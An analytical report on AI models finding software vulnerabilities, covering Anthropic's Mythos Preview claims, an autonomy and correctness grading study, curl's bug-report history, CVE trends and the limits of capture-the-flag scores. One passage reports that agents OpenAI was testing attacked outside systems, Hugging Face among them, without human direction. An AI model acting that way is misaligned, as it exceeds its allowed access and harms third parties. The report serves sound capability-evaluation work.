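Only Anthropic saw its runs, so readers cannot check the number of attempts, the costs, or the claim that nobody helped the model after the first prompt. The test with five crash tiers is also private. In April, more than 99% of the vulnerabilities were still unpatched, so Anthropic could not safely describe them.

As a partial remedy, Carlini and colleagues published hashes of some of the unreleased reports and exploits. A hash is a short string that anyone can calculate from a document, but nobody can feasibly recover the document from it or write a different document with the same hash. When Anthropic releases one of these reports, readers can therefore confirm that the company already had it in April. Until then the hash proves very little, and Carlini and colleagues concede that the hashed file could be empty.

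They promised to replace each hash with the document no later than 135 days after reporting the flaw. For a flaw reported on the day of the announcement, that meant 20 August. In the middle of July, the announcement still showed only hashes. The dashboard that Anthropic maintains has since made many findings public, and some of them resemble the promised ones:

| Promised in April | Similar finding on the dashboard by 2 November |
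|---|---|
| A flaw in software that runs virtual machines | CVE-2026-5747 in Firecracker |
| A certificate bypass in a cryptography library | CVE-2026-34580 in Botan |
| A further FreeBSD flaw, with an exploit | CVE-2026-5398, which lets a local user take control |
| Linux flaws that let a local user take control | CVE-2026-31554 and CVE-2026-43074 |
| Exploit chains for web browsers | None listed |
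| A way past a smartphone's lock screen | None listed |

These matches are guesses from the descriptions, because the dashboard does not link its entries to the April hashes. The hashes cannot be compared directly, since the April ones are 224 bits long and the dashboard's are 512. The lock-screen flaw may never appear on the dashboard, which covers only open-source software. The dashboard does list CVE-2026-5194, a critical flaw in the cryptography library wolfSSL that let an attacker forge website certificates. Anthropic had promised a full technical analysis of it in May.

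Epoch AI notes that Mozilla, which had early access to Mythos Preview, considered it as good as elite security researchers, although the model had not found any entirely new class of vulnerability. Mozilla could judge the bugs in its own browser but could not see Anthropic's failed runs on OpenBSD. To check the success rates, outsiders would need transcripts of all the runs, including those that found no bug.

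## What maintainers, reviewers and public records confirm

Outsiders can see what happens to an AI company's bug reports, though they cannot see its failed runs. Reviewers check some of the reports, maintainers accept or reject them, and public catalogues list many of the flaws. In November 2026, Lbath and colleagues, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and two universities, collected the published claims about AI and compared them with a decade of vulnerability records.

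### How the study grades a claim

Lbath and colleagues split vulnerability research into four tasks: finding a flaw, proving it is real, writing a fix, and judging whether a fix is right. They rate each task separately, because a system that finds bugs by itself may still need a person to fix them. Their autonomy scale, modeled on the one for self-driving cars, runs from A0 to A5 depending on how much of the task a person still does. At A1 the system only gives advice, and up to A3 a person still sets the steps, prepares each target or helps when the system gets stuck. At A4 the system completes the task on a given target without help. At A5 it also picks its own targets, and can work on many over long periods and recover from its own failures.

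A second scale gives the share of delivered results that are correct. At C0 most are wrong, and the autonomy level does not count. At C1 most are right. At C2 they are right as often as an expert's, or about nine times in ten where nobody has published an expert rate. C3 requires the same accuracy on code that experts and fuzzers had already examined for years. The scale leaves out missed flaws because nobody knows how many there are. A cautious system that reports ten flaws, all real, therefore scores higher than one that reports 1,200, of which 900 are real.

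The evidence is also graded. E1 is the developer's claim alone, E2 adds details that others can check, such as named targets, and E3 requires confirmation by an independent party.

AI agents did most of the grading. They searched a collection of 53,057 sources and had to support each rating with a quotation. A program found 99.6% of the quotations word for word in the sources, which rules out invented quotations but not misread ones. Two of the authors then rated 16 combinations of task and type of access, and agreed with the agents' autonomy level on only ten (63%). After the two authors wrote down the rules they had been applying, the agents rated everything again. The authors then agreed with the agents on the highest level for 15 of the 16 (94%), and on 107 of the 119 individual results that they kept (90%).

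The later figures are a weaker test than the first because the agents had adopted the authors' rules, and the authors were checking the agents' answers instead of rating the results from scratch. Still, the two authors agreed with each other on only 88% of the results they both rated. The scoring agents also ran on Claude models, so they were grading claims by the company that makes those models. The main protection against any resulting bias is that the authors checked every result themselves.

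On this scale, AI systems reached A4 for finding flaws in June 2025, based on results from an agent built by the security company XBOW. The organisations that received its reports judged them genuine in 72% of 886 closed cases, though XBOW's staff had reviewed the reports before sending them. Without this result, the date moves to August 2025, when a system for Android apps confirmed 97% of the zero-days it reported. Claude Mythos Preview reached A4 with C3 correctness in May 2026. The first A5 result, in July 2026, was accidental. Without human direction, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They found and exploited unknown vulnerabilities over days to weeks.

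### How often the reports are right

Mythos Preview's rating depends largely on a review of 1,752 flaws that the model had found in open-source software and classified as high or critical in severity. Six outside firms did nearly all the checking. Anthropic announced in May that 1,587 of the flaws (90.6%) were real, but only 1,094 (62.4%) were high or critical in severity. About three in ten of the real flaws were less serious than the model had estimated.

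An earlier check had suggested much closer agreement. Carlini and colleagues reported in April that expert contractors had reviewed 198 reports and given the same severity as the model in 89% of cases, and a severity within one level in 98%. They said that if this held for the remaining findings, there would be over a thousand more critical flaws. That level of agreement did not hold for the high and critical ratings checked by May. The first sample may have included flaws that the model had rated as minor.

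Maintainers gave even lower ratings. Garrity (2026) examined Anthropic's public ledger of findings in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, written for VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data. Among findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Maintainers know more about how people use their software, but some may be reluctant to call their own mistakes critical.

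Garrity also doubted Anthropic's rate of real findings, because the ledger contained 245 withdrawn reports and only 202 fixed ones. These numbers don't give an error rate, because more than 2,000 other reports were still open and a report can be withdrawn without being wrong. In 18 cases, somebody had fixed the flaw before Anthropic reported it. But the withdrawals do suggest that a reviewer's check doesn't settle whether a report is valid.

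The review also covers only part of what the models produce. On 2 November, Anthropic's dashboard listed 37,966 candidates. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability before any checking. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376, or about one in six. Anthropic had sent another 3,225 straight to maintainers, warning that they might include false positives. The 94% confirmation rate does not apply to those 3,225 or to the candidates that nobody has reviewed.

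Across the projects that Lbath and colleagues examined, the share of confirmed reports ranged from about 5% at curl in 2025 to 97% at wolfSSL, a maker of encryption software. The curl figure covers every security report the project received, whether or not AI was used. The wolfSSL figure comes from the company's October 2026 announcement about its part in an Anthropic security programme. The gap therefore reflects who sent the reports and when, as well as how good AI is at finding bugs.

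### From false reports to too many real ones at curl

curl transfers data over networks and runs in phones, cars, televisions and most other connected devices. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, has published figures on its security reports for years, so curl offers an unusually long record of what one project received.

| Reports | Claims | Confirmed vulnerabilities | Other real bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
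| Paid reports up to October 2024 | 477 | 73 (15.4%) | 92 (19.4%) |
| All reports, first half of 2025 | About two a week | About 5% | Not given |
| Lists from ZeroPath and AISLE, autumn 2025 | 809 | Not given separately | About 15% led to fixes |
| Mythos Preview scan, May 2026 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Trail of Bits with OpenAI, June 2026 | 22 | 1 | Not given |
| Anthropic's OSS Scanner, November 2026 | 45 | 5 (11%) | 36 (80%) |

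The first row comes from *curl bug-bounty stats* (Stenberg, 2024) and covers curl's programme of paying people to find vulnerabilities. The following summer, in *Death by a thousand slops*, Stenberg (2025) complained that about 20% of the year's reports were "AI slop", or worthless machine-written text. Many others seemed to be wrong for the same reason, but the people who sent them had hidden it better. Checking the reports was slow and, he wrote later, took a "serious mental toll".

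Daniel Stenberg was still complaining about false AI reports when accurate ones began to arrive. In August 2025, Google's Big Sleep team reported a real vulnerability in curl. It was the first report Stenberg had seen that apparently used AI to identify a security problem in curl correctly. A researcher named Joshua Rogers then sent long lists of possible mistakes, found mostly with a code analyser called ZeroPath, and Stanislav Fort sent others from AISLE. In the October issue of his weekly email, *Daniel's week*, Stenberg (2025) counted 809 suspected issues in all, about 15% of which led to fixes in curl. He praised the lists despite that low share, because they contained few obvious false positives and many small flaws, some in code that other tools had barely examined.

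curl stopped paying for reports on 1 February 2026. In March it returned to HackerOne, the website through which it had received them, and the false reports almost disappeared. Stenberg wrote in April that 15% to 16% of reports were again real vulnerabilities, at about twice the volume of 2025. Better models are one likely reason. Another is that people who sent in junk for the chance of a reward no longer had a motive. The curl figures cannot separate the two, but maintainers of more than two dozen other projects, including the Linux kernel and Python, told Stenberg in an informal poll that they saw the same trend. This suggests that curl's decision about money was not the main cause.

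Stenberg remained sceptical of Mythos Preview, the most publicised model. A scan with it in May reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in curl. After several hours of work, curl's security team accepted one as a vulnerability, at low severity. Three of the others were false positives that described documented behaviour, and one was an ordinary bug. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about the model had been "primarily marketing". He acknowledged that comparing it with earlier tools wasn't quite fair, because those tools had already found the easier bugs and led to between 200 and 300 fixes.

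In September, Luna Tong of Anthropic used the company's new scanner to find a much more serious flaw in curl, a use-after-free that could let a malicious server run code on a machine uploading a file to it. The curl project rated the flaw's severity high. It had published only two others at that level since 2021, according to Stenberg (2026). An attack would need many conditions to hold at once, and the most likely result was a crash.

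In November, the same scanner listed 45 vulnerabilities in curl. curl accepted five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity, and treated 36 as ordinary bugs. Three others were not bugs, and one was completely wrong because its proposed fix would have created the flaw it warned about. The confirmation rate was therefore 11% if only vulnerabilities count, or 91% if all bugs do. Stenberg judged the reports to be of high quality but "way too eager to call them vulnerabilities". curl had also recently raised its standard for accepting vulnerabilities, so it might have accepted more of them a year earlier.

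By then, the number of good reports had become a bigger problem than the bad ones. In May, curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the rate of 2024, and Stenberg was spending nearly all his working time on them. The maintainers accepted no vulnerability reports in July so that they could recover. Since 26 October they have asked people to report minor flaws in public, where more volunteers can help, even though this gives attackers more time to exploit them. Stenberg said the maintainers could quickly tell that over 90% of the reports from recent years were below high severity. Many describe combinations of settings that no real program would use. By mid-November, curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, more than its paid programme had confirmed in total up to October 2024.

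### What the public catalogue can tell us

The increase at curl was part of a general one. Lbath and colleagues found 89,749 new CVE records from January through October 2026, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025. The monthly count rose from 4,302 in January 2026 to 16,949 in October. In 2025, 268 records named an AI system as the finder. Between January and October 2026, 2,290 did, or about 2.6% of the total for those months.

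The true share must be higher, but the catalogue doesn't contain enough information to calculate it. Only 43% of the 2026 records name a finder, and most of those don't mention the tool the finder used. Stenberg says AI played some part in all of the hundreds of reports curl had received in recent months, yet a typical record would credit only a person. In April, VulnCheck looked for the results of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for giving selected organisations early access to Mythos Preview. It found 40 records that credited Anthropic's researchers and only one that named the programme.

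It would also be wrong to attribute the whole increase to AI. Two thirds of it came from six of the organisations that issue CVE records, so a change in how a few of them work could greatly affect the total. Maintainers also cannot keep trivial flaws out of the records. If curl refuses to issue a record for a real vulnerability, the finder can appeal and someone else will issue it. Epoch AI tried to avoid low-quality records by counting only those from 21 large organisations. It thinks easier discovery almost certainly caused some of the increase, but allows for other causes.

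Some patterns in the records fit a large contribution from AI. Organisations that issue records for their own software published 2.8 times as many as a year earlier, while third parties published 1.6 times as many. Lbath and colleagues take this as a sign that code owners have gained the most from AI searches. First-time finders' share of credits had declined for several years, but it rose from 51% in 2025 to 70% in 2026, as one would expect if AI allowed people with little experience to find vulnerabilities.

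The share of records rated high or critical also rose, from 46% in 2025 to 56% between July and October 2026, and it still rose when comparing only the same issuers and the same types of flaw. But flaws in records that name an AI system were rated no more severe than flaws in other records from the same issuers. AI may find the same mix of flaws as people do, or it may also have found many of the flaws in the other records.

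The clearest change concerns severe flaws that were at least ten years old. Between July and October 2026, people reported 6 to 11 times as many of them each month as they had the year before. Much of this increase reflects growth in all records, which in October reached about 4.3 times the monthly average for 2025. But the share of flaws that were old also rose, by 6 to 9 percentage points. The figures for old bugs cover only flaws whose age Lbath and colleagues could work out. They could do this for most flaws in the Linux kernel but only 2% to 3% of the rest, so it is unclear whether old bugs are surfacing as quickly in other software.

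### Repairs and attacks have kept their old pace

Lbath and colleagues found little sign of the slower repairs and faster attacks that many people expected from this flood of discoveries. They sampled 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes researchers' reports to software companies and sets a 120-day deadline. Among repaired flaws, the median time to a fix was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. For Google's Chrome browser, the median was 44 days in 2025 and between 36 and 45 in 2026. Chrome's developers fixed flaws faster when the report named an AI system, in 16 to 26 days.

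The median repair time includes only flaws that have been fixed, so it can stay steady while a company fixes the easy cases on time and lets a backlog of harder ones grow. The most recent quarter in the Zero Day Initiative sample had the highest median in the series, 148 days, but it covers only six weeks and 28 repairs. None of the sampled advisories credits an AI system.

Lbath and colleagues studied attacks using the US government's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. Among flaws that entered the catalogue within 90 days of their CVE record, the median delay was two to five days in every year from 2022 to 2026. Between 24% and 30% were listed on or before the day of the record, with no trend. The 2026 figures stop with records from the middle of July, before the attacks on PHP and the largest monthly totals of new flaws. The delay figures also measure how soon attacks follow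 disclosure, so they would not show an increase in the number of attacks.

According to Mandiant, a security company that investigates break-ins, the average time from a patch to the first known attack fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to 5 days in 2023. In 2025 it was an estimated minus 7 days, meaning that attacks typically began before the patch. Most of this drop happened before language models were finding vulnerabilities in real software, so AI cannot explain that part.

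In tests, AI can already work much faster than the attackers in these records. Mythos Preview wrote browser exploits within hours of seeing a public patch. Lbath and colleagues offer two explanations for why the records have not changed. Defenders may be handling more flaws, and more serious ones, at the same speed as before. Alternatively, attackers may not yet use AI on a large scale, or may use it in ways the catalogues do not capture. The available data are not enough to tell which explanation is right, and both could be partly true.

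### Most reports sent in bulk remain unfixed

The chance that a flaw gets fixed varies much more between programmes than the time to fix does between years. Lbath and colleagues compiled these counts, which are cumulative except where the table gives a time limit:

| Programme | How the reports reach the developers | Reported | Fixed | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Sleep, to October 2026 | Selected reports | 87 | 82 | 94% |
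| Google Project Zero, 2019 to 2021 | Selected reports | 376 | 351 | 93% |
| OSS-Fuzz, within 90 days | Built into the project's own testing | 23,907 | 16,952 | 71% |
| syzbot, within 90 days | In bulk | 8,387 | 2,168 | 26% |
| Anthropic, after outside review | In bulk | 1,871 | 464 | 25% |
| OpenAI's Patch the Planet | In bulk | 2,118 | 506 | 24% |
| XBOW, to June 2025 | In bulk | 1,060 | 130 | 12% |
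| Anthropic, sent directly | In bulk | 3,216 | 165 | 5% |

AI did not create this problem, which already appears in the 2019 to 2023 figures for syzbot, an automated fuzzer for the Linux kernel. A low share of fixed reports does not mean that the reports were false. Anthropic's reviewed reports had passed an outside check, yet three quarters of them were still unfixed.

The programmes differ in too many ways to show that sending fewer reports would raise the share fixed. Big Sleep's 87 reports may have described more serious flaws or gone to projects with more staff. Some bulk reports were probably also recent. When Anthropic announced in May that maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 high- and critical-severity flaws it had reported, many were still within the usual 90-day period. But the company also called the low number a genuine problem. Some maintainers had asked it to slow down because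 they needed more time to design patches.

By October 2025, AI could also write patches for real software without help. How much work this saves depends on the quality of the patch. Some of the fixes that came with Anthropic's 45 reports to curl were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to work through a very long report and write the fix. OpenAI reports a much better result from Defense Factory, a system for its partners, where only 0.53% of fixes were withdrawn. Lbath and colleagues consider repair the least measured part of the field. They recommend that owners search their own code, because the people who receive the findings can then also fix the code.

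### When anyone could use similar systems

Companies that restrict their strongest models hope to give defenders time to fix flaws. To estimate how much time this gives them, Lbath and colleagues dated the first system to find flaws without help at each level of correctness. They then looked for the first such system that anyone could sign up for, and the first built on an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

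| Finding flaws without help (A4) | First system of any kind | First public system | First open-weight system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most results correct (C1) | June 2025 | November 2025 | April 2026 |
| As accurate as an expert (C2) | August 2025 | May 2026 | October 2026 |
| Expert accuracy on long-audited code (C3) | May 2026 | None by 7 November 2026 | None by 7 November 2026 |

The public system that reached C2 was Aikido Attack, a commercial agent, and a security firm confirmed 96% of its findings. The first open-weight system in the table used Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, to find flaws that Chrome's developers confirmed. The October date is less certain because it comes from one study of one company's code. In that study, 94.5% of the reports produced with DeepSeek V4 Pro were correct.

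The real delays are probably shorter than the table suggests, because a model counts only once somebody has used it in this way and published the results. Across twelve security benchmarks, open-weight models matched the scores of closed models about eight months later. The gap was smaller for GLM-5.3, an open-weight model released in August 2026, four months after Anthropic gave its partners access to Mythos Preview. In Anthropic's own test on known browser flaws, GLM-5.3 produced complete exploits in 12% of 410 attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos Preview, a difference small enough to be chance.

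Open-weight models have made less progress in repairing software. Lbath and colleagues infer from benchmarks that these models can write correct patches without help, but found no direct demonstration on real software. Volunteer maintainers who cannot pay for a commercial model would need this ability to keep up with vulnerability reports, while attackers have no use for it.

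## What the finds imply about the limit suggested by capture-the-flag scores

Gemini 1.5 Pro solved only three of Cybench's 40 puzzles, but it found a previously unknown bug in SQLite, which is major software. One success is enough to show that the model can find such a flaw, even if many earlier runs failed. It does not show how often the model would succeed, how much help it needs or whether it could build an attack.

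### Which claims the finds refute

A find by one model does not refute a claim about another. The table applies six versions of the inability claim to the three models that searched the code themselves. "Open" means only that no known find contradicts the claim, which may still be false.

| Claim that the model cannot: | Gemini 1.5 Pro (2024) | o3 (2025) | Claude Mythos Preview (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
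| find an unknown flaw in major software, even with help | Refuted by the SQLite bug | Refuted by the Linux logoff bug | Refuted by the OpenBSD bug |
| find one in a given program without human help | Open | Open | Refuted by the OpenBSD bug, on Anthropic's account |
| find flaws reliably | Open, with no count of runs | Open, with one new flaw in 100 runs | Refuted for searches of several hundred runs, open for a single run |
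| turn a flaw into a working attack | Open | Open | Refuted by the FreeBSD takeover |
| give a non-expert a working attack | Open | Open | Contradicted by an anecdote |
| take over the Linux kernel from another computer | Open | Open | Open, after several thousand scans |

The OpenSSL flaw of 2024 is not in the table because the model only wrote a test, and a fuzzer found the flaw. This case refutes only the claim that such a model could not contribute to a discovery.

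Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find remotely exploitable flaws overnight and had a complete, working exploit the next morning. The anecdote matters because the safety case template by Goemans and colleagues uses a technical non-expert in its worked example. But Carlini and colleagues do not say how many engineers tried this or how often the model found nothing, and engineers at an AI company know more about software than most beginners do.

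Evaluators had mostly made weaker claims than the one in the first row of the table. Pattern Labs expected o3 to give an attacker limited help, and OpenAI's rating concerned what the model could automate. Heelan is an expert who read the reports himself and built no exploit, so his find contradicts neither judgement. But it weakens the premise behind them, that a model has to do well on capture-the-flag puzzles before it can help anyone find serious flaws.

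### Four finds side by side

This table adds code-bison, which SC Media names as the model behind the OpenSSL test.

| | Gemini 1.5 Pro | code-bison | o3 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF score at the time | 3 of 40 on Cybench, one attempt each | None known | 59% of OpenAI's professional tasks, 12 attempts each | All 35 Cybench puzzles that Anthropic ran |
| Find | SQLite `generate_series` bug | OpenSSL curve bug | Linux file-server logoff bug | OpenBSD TCP bug |
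| Starting hint | A recent code change | A function to test and the code around it | 12,000 lines of code and the type of bug | One file to focus on |
| Tools | Code browser, debugger, Python | Compiler, test runs and a fuzzer | None | Command line, debugger and the running program |
| Human part | Chose SQLite and filtered the code changes | Built the system and reviewed the crashes | Chose the code, read the reports and recognised the true one | Chose the project and checked the serious reports |
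| Attempts | Not published | Not published | 100 | About 1,000 |
| Exploit shown | No | No | No | Remote crash only, but a full takeover with a FreeBSD flaw |

Of these models, only Gemini 1.5 Pro and o3 show a gap between capture-the-flag scores and performance on real software. They are therefore the only evidence that low scores misled people, and o3's score was middling. code-bison has no known score to compare, and Mythos Preview was excellent at both.

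### Why a model with a modest score could find a real flaw

In all four searches, the model had only part of the program to search. Gemini started from a code change that gave it a theory to test, and Heelan told o3 which kind of bug to look for. But the code change did not point to the faulty function, and models also get help in capture-the-flag puzzles, which have few files and are certain to contain a weakness. Gemini did poorly on Cybench when it had guiding questions, so a narrower search probably explains only part of its success with SQLite.

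Tests built from known flaws can give an agent even more help that someone searching for an unknown flaw wouldn't get. *SEC-bench Pro* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that some supply a crash report or a description that names the faulty function. Others supply a ready-made fuzz harness, so the agent can succeed by altering input bytes without understanding much of the program.

Better tools explain more of Gemini's result. Google's earlier agent, Naptime, had already shown how much a debugger and other tools could raise the same model's test scores. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026) similarly reports that, across the benchmarks it reviews, giving a model an agent's tools made more difference than moving to the next generation of models. But tools cannot explain o3's find, because Heelan gave it none.

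Automatic checks helped in three of the four cases. An assertion stopped SQLite, AddressSanitizer checked for memory errors as OpenSSL processed the fuzzer's inputs, and Mythos Preview could run OpenBSD and see it crash. But capture-the-flag puzzles have an automatic check too, because the flag is either right or wrong. Searching real software differs in that any serious flaw counts as a success, whereas a puzzle accepts only one answer. Gemini, for example, was looking for a different mistake when it crashed SQLite.

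Heelan checked o3's reports and picked the true one out of many false ones, which nobody does for a model taking a capture-the-flag test. His checking largely explains how o3 produced something useful despite its low success rate. Human checking explains much less of what Mythos Preview achieved, because that model tested suspected vulnerabilities itself before any person saw them.

CTF tasks also require skills that these finds did not. Gemini, code-bison and o3 never had to take control of a system, while a CTF task usually gives no credit until the attack works. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026) breaks down what agents did in 1,435 attempts at CTF tasks. About 52% of the steps gathered information about the target, 19% analysed its weaknesses and 15% exploited them. Cryptography tasks also require mathematics that has little to do with reading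 a database's source code. A model could therefore be fairly good at spotting coding mistakes and still score badly.

Finally, a famous program can contain an easy bug in code that nobody has tested. This explanation fits the first two finds well, since the usual fuzzers never tested the faulty code in SQLite or, by Google's account, in OpenSSL. But it is a poor fit for Mythos Preview's finds in OpenBSD and FFmpeg, which were both in heavily used code.

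### What a 1% success rate looks like

Repeated attempts best explain o3's find. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of solving a task on each attempt. On a test of 40 such tasks with one attempt at each, it would solve 0.4 tasks on average and have a 67% chance (0.99⁴⁰) of scoring 0%.

Suppose someone runs the same model 1,000 times. The expected number of successes is 1,000 × 0.01 = 10, and the actual number will usually fall between 4 and 16. The chance of no successes is about 1 in 23,000. At $20 a run, roughly the average in Anthropic's OpenBSD search, the ten successes would cost about $2,000 each. The model is the same in the test and the search, and both results are accurate.

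The model may find the same flaw in all ten successes. The person running the search also has to pick out the correct reports. At Heelan's ratio of true to false reports, ten correct ones would come with about 500 false ones. An attacker with a crash detector can automatically discard most of the false reports, unless the bug depends on timing.

*CWE-bench* (2026), which asks agents to find and repair flaws in real projects, found that retries help some agents more than others and that a single pass rate does not show this. On Cybench, GPT-4o solved only two more puzzles when given two extra attempts, and some of those it still failed were probably beyond its ability.

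These explanations make the two finds much less surprising. Gemini had good tools, a build of SQLite that stopped at the first error, and a neglected piece of code. o3 had 100 attempts and an expert to read the results. Each model could have made its find without much more skill than its capture-the-flag score suggested, although the scores were a poor guide to what people could do with that skill.

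### Whether the scores were too low, fair or too high

Naptime is the best evidence that the early scores were too low. If a debugger and repeated attempts multiply a model's score, the original score reflected the set-up as much as the model. In a more recent example, Milner and colleagues tested six strong models from 2026 on Cybench with a limit of $3 per attempt. The median model recovered 36% of the flags, although Claude Opus 4.6, an older model than some of them, had scored 100% when Anthropic ran the test. The six included weaker open models, so the budget does not account for the whole difference. Still, someone who saw only the 36% could think that the puzzles were hard for 2026 models.

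Others can reasonably answer that the scores were fair. Zhang and colleagues measured what a model did by itself in one attempt, while the finds of 2024 and 2025 came from experts and models working together over many attempts, so the two don't contradict each other. On this view, Heelan's 100 runs even confirm the low scores, because o3 failed at the larger task almost every time.

This describes the early finds well, but it offers little reassurance about attacks, since attackers can work with models too. Many of the safety thresholds that Jackson and colleagues collected concern this kind of teamwork. Amazon's is whether a model would enable a moderately skilled person to discover new, high-value vulnerabilities. One condition in the policy of Magic, a company that builds coding models, is that the model makes it at least ten times cheaper for a malicious expert to discover new zero-days.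 Testing the model alone cannot settle whether either threshold is met. OpenAI's "Critical" threshold, by contrast, covers zero-day exploits that a model develops without human intervention, so a test without human help is appropriate for it.

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 argue that capture-the-flag (CTF) scores overstate how well AI systems would perform in real attacks. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 81 papers on AI systems that simulate attacks and concluded that CTF-style tests tend to overestimate real-world ability. In one benchmark it covered, every agent scored zero on tasks where the target was behind a web firewall, which blocks suspicious requests.

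Agents can also get a flag without doing what the puzzle was meant to test. Milner and colleagues reconstructed each attempt from its log and checked whether an attack came before the flag. The share of recovered flags that followed a demonstrated exploit varied by benchmark, from 62% on Cybench to 87%. Counting only those flags lowered every model's score by 17% to 23% and changed their ranking, but it also excluded some legitimate solutions. In 127 cases the flag appeared only in the model's own reasoning, and human reviewers judged that the model had worked it out in 115 of them and remembered it from training in nine. Two AI models did most of the judging. Security researchers who checked 92 cases without seeing the verdicts agreed with about nine in ten.

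Public solutions may also inflate scores. Milner and colleagues cite a comparison in which agents solved 14.4% of reused puzzles and 6.3% of puzzles in live competitions, though the live puzzles may have been harder. GPT-5's success in live events shows that a strong model does not depend on published solutions.

These problems don't affect real finds, because there is no flag to look up and no published solution to remember. The papers that call CTF scores too high are mainly about breaking into defended systems, which takes many steps and can go wrong at each one. The finds are mainly evidence about spotting mistakes in source code. A CTF score can therefore overstate a model's ability to break into systems and still understate its ability to spot those mistakes. For 2024 and 2025, the evidence best fits the view that the scores were a fair measure of what a model could do unaided, but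 they should never have been treated as a limit on what a person could do with the model.

### Successes reach the public more often than failures

The public record of AI finds is a poor sample of AI searches, because companies that sell security tools or AI models gain from announcing a serious flaw but not from announcing a search that found nothing. Google did not say how many code changes Big Sleep examined before finding the SQLite bug, and AISLE did not say how many of its OpenSSL reports were rejected.

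Despite this selection, one real flaw is enough to prove that a model can find one. But the selection makes any estimate of reliability much less trustworthy. Wang and colleagues did report how many projects their agents had searched, and the agents found nothing in most of them. A list of the flaws alone would have made the agents look far more reliable.

Lbath and colleagues deal with this by giving more weight to reports that include a total. If a result has a stated total and covers several hundred findings, it can establish a model's level by itself, but a small sample needs support from other evidence. They also advise anyone who uses AI to search for vulnerabilities to publish the number of targets and reports behind each result.

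Other pressures make the public record understate what AI can do. Finders keep flaws secret until software developers have fixed them, so at any moment the public knows about fewer finds than the AI companies do. Criminals and intelligence agencies do not announce their finds. An AI company that wants to release a model also has a reason to publish the model's failures, because low scores support the case that it is safe. OpenAI has had reasons to publicise both failures and successes at different times. It cited o3's weak results when it rated that model, and it publicised GPT-5.6 Sol's part in finding the PHP flaw.

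Reported failures are most useful when the company wanted to succeed and gave a count, as Anthropic did for remote attacks on Linux. Such figures can go out of date quickly, as Anthropic's figures for Firefox exploits did within a month.

### Once models solve every puzzle

An inability argument is based on a model's failures, so it can't be made from capture-the-flag puzzles once a model solves them all. The puzzles then no longer set an upper limit on what the model can do. A perfect score also doesn't prove that the model can attack real systems, as Opus 4.6's trouble with Firefox exploits showed.

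Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues (2025) say in *Cybersecurity AI* that well-built agents have made the usual kind of CTF, a set of separate puzzles, "a solved game". Their own agent captured 41 of 45 flags at one competition for AI teams. At another event, it solved a 400-point puzzle in under seven minutes by searching a program file for the word "flag", as a hint in the puzzle suggested. But they thought that systems trained on puzzles might fail against unfamiliar software or active defenders, and recommended contests in which teams attack and defend at the same time. They work for the company that makes the agent, so their ranking of it deserves caution, but their doubts about the puzzles are more credible because they make the agent's results less impressive. The finds of 2026 have since shown that at least the strongest models can succeed against unfamiliar software.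 There is much less public evidence about how models perform against active defenders.

Models can still score low on old puzzles, as the $3 limit shows. If a developer reported such a score today, it would reflect the developer's budget more than the model's ability.

### What an inability argument would need now

A developer could still try to show that a model cannot find or exploit serious flaws, but would need evidence quite different from a capture-the-flag score.

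The model should search current versions of real software. But a failed search means little if the program had no flaw to find, so the test also needs flaws that the testers know about and the model does not, like the Kerberos bug in Heelan's benchmark. *CWE-bench* keeps 150 of its 250 tasks private for this purpose. In Anthropic's test on smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer digital money, Cheng and colleagues instead used 12 attacks reported only after the models' training data ended.

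Testers should make as many attempts as an attacker could afford, which is much harder than it seems. If a model fails *n* independent attempts in a row, a tester can be 95% confident only that its success rate is below *p*, where (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. For large *n*, *p* is about 3/*n*.

| Failed attempts in a row | Highest success rate not ruled out | Successes that an attacker could expect in 1,000 runs at that rate |
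|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 950 |
| 12 | 22% | 221 |
| 100 | 3% | 30 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3 |
| 58,000 | 0.005% | 0.05 |

If a tester matches the attacker's 1,000 runs and sees no success, the model could still give the attacker three successes. To show that the attacker's chance of even one success is below 5%, the tester would need about 58,000 runs, all of them failures. At $20 a run, that would cost more than a million dollars for one kind of target. Tests that record partial progress can reduce the number of runs needed. ExploitBench checks 16 separate steps towards a complete exploit, and a model that never gets past the early ones is probably further from success than a count of failures alone would show.

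Good tools matter just as much, and the developer's own may not be the best. *Safety Cases* (2024), an early outline of such arguments, calls for models to fail even after training on the tasks, and for evidence that this training reliably draws out the skill. It also calls for the developer to show that the model will remain unable to do the tasks as it learns or changes during deployment. This is especially hard to show for a model that anyone can download, because other people can improve its tools and retrain it indefinitely.

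If the threshold is about how much a model helps people, the test should include people as well. An expert and a beginner should each work with the model for as long as a serious attacker would, since their results could differ greatly. In *From Controlled to the Wild*, Conde, Mendes and colleagues (2026) propose that evaluators testing AI agents that simulate attacks should count confirmed vulnerabilities instead of flags, repeat each run, and report the time and cost. They would also add up the different flaws an agent finds over several runs, because an agent that does only moderately well in each run can still find many in total. Most of them work at Ethiack, a security company, but they have published their code and reference data.

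All the failures should be public, along with the conditions that produced them. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues complain that Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5 omitted the agent's design, the tokens it used and the cost, although some challenges had up to 30 attempts. Without these details, a high score is hard to interpret, and a low score would be useless as evidence of a limit because readers could not tell how hard anyone had tried.

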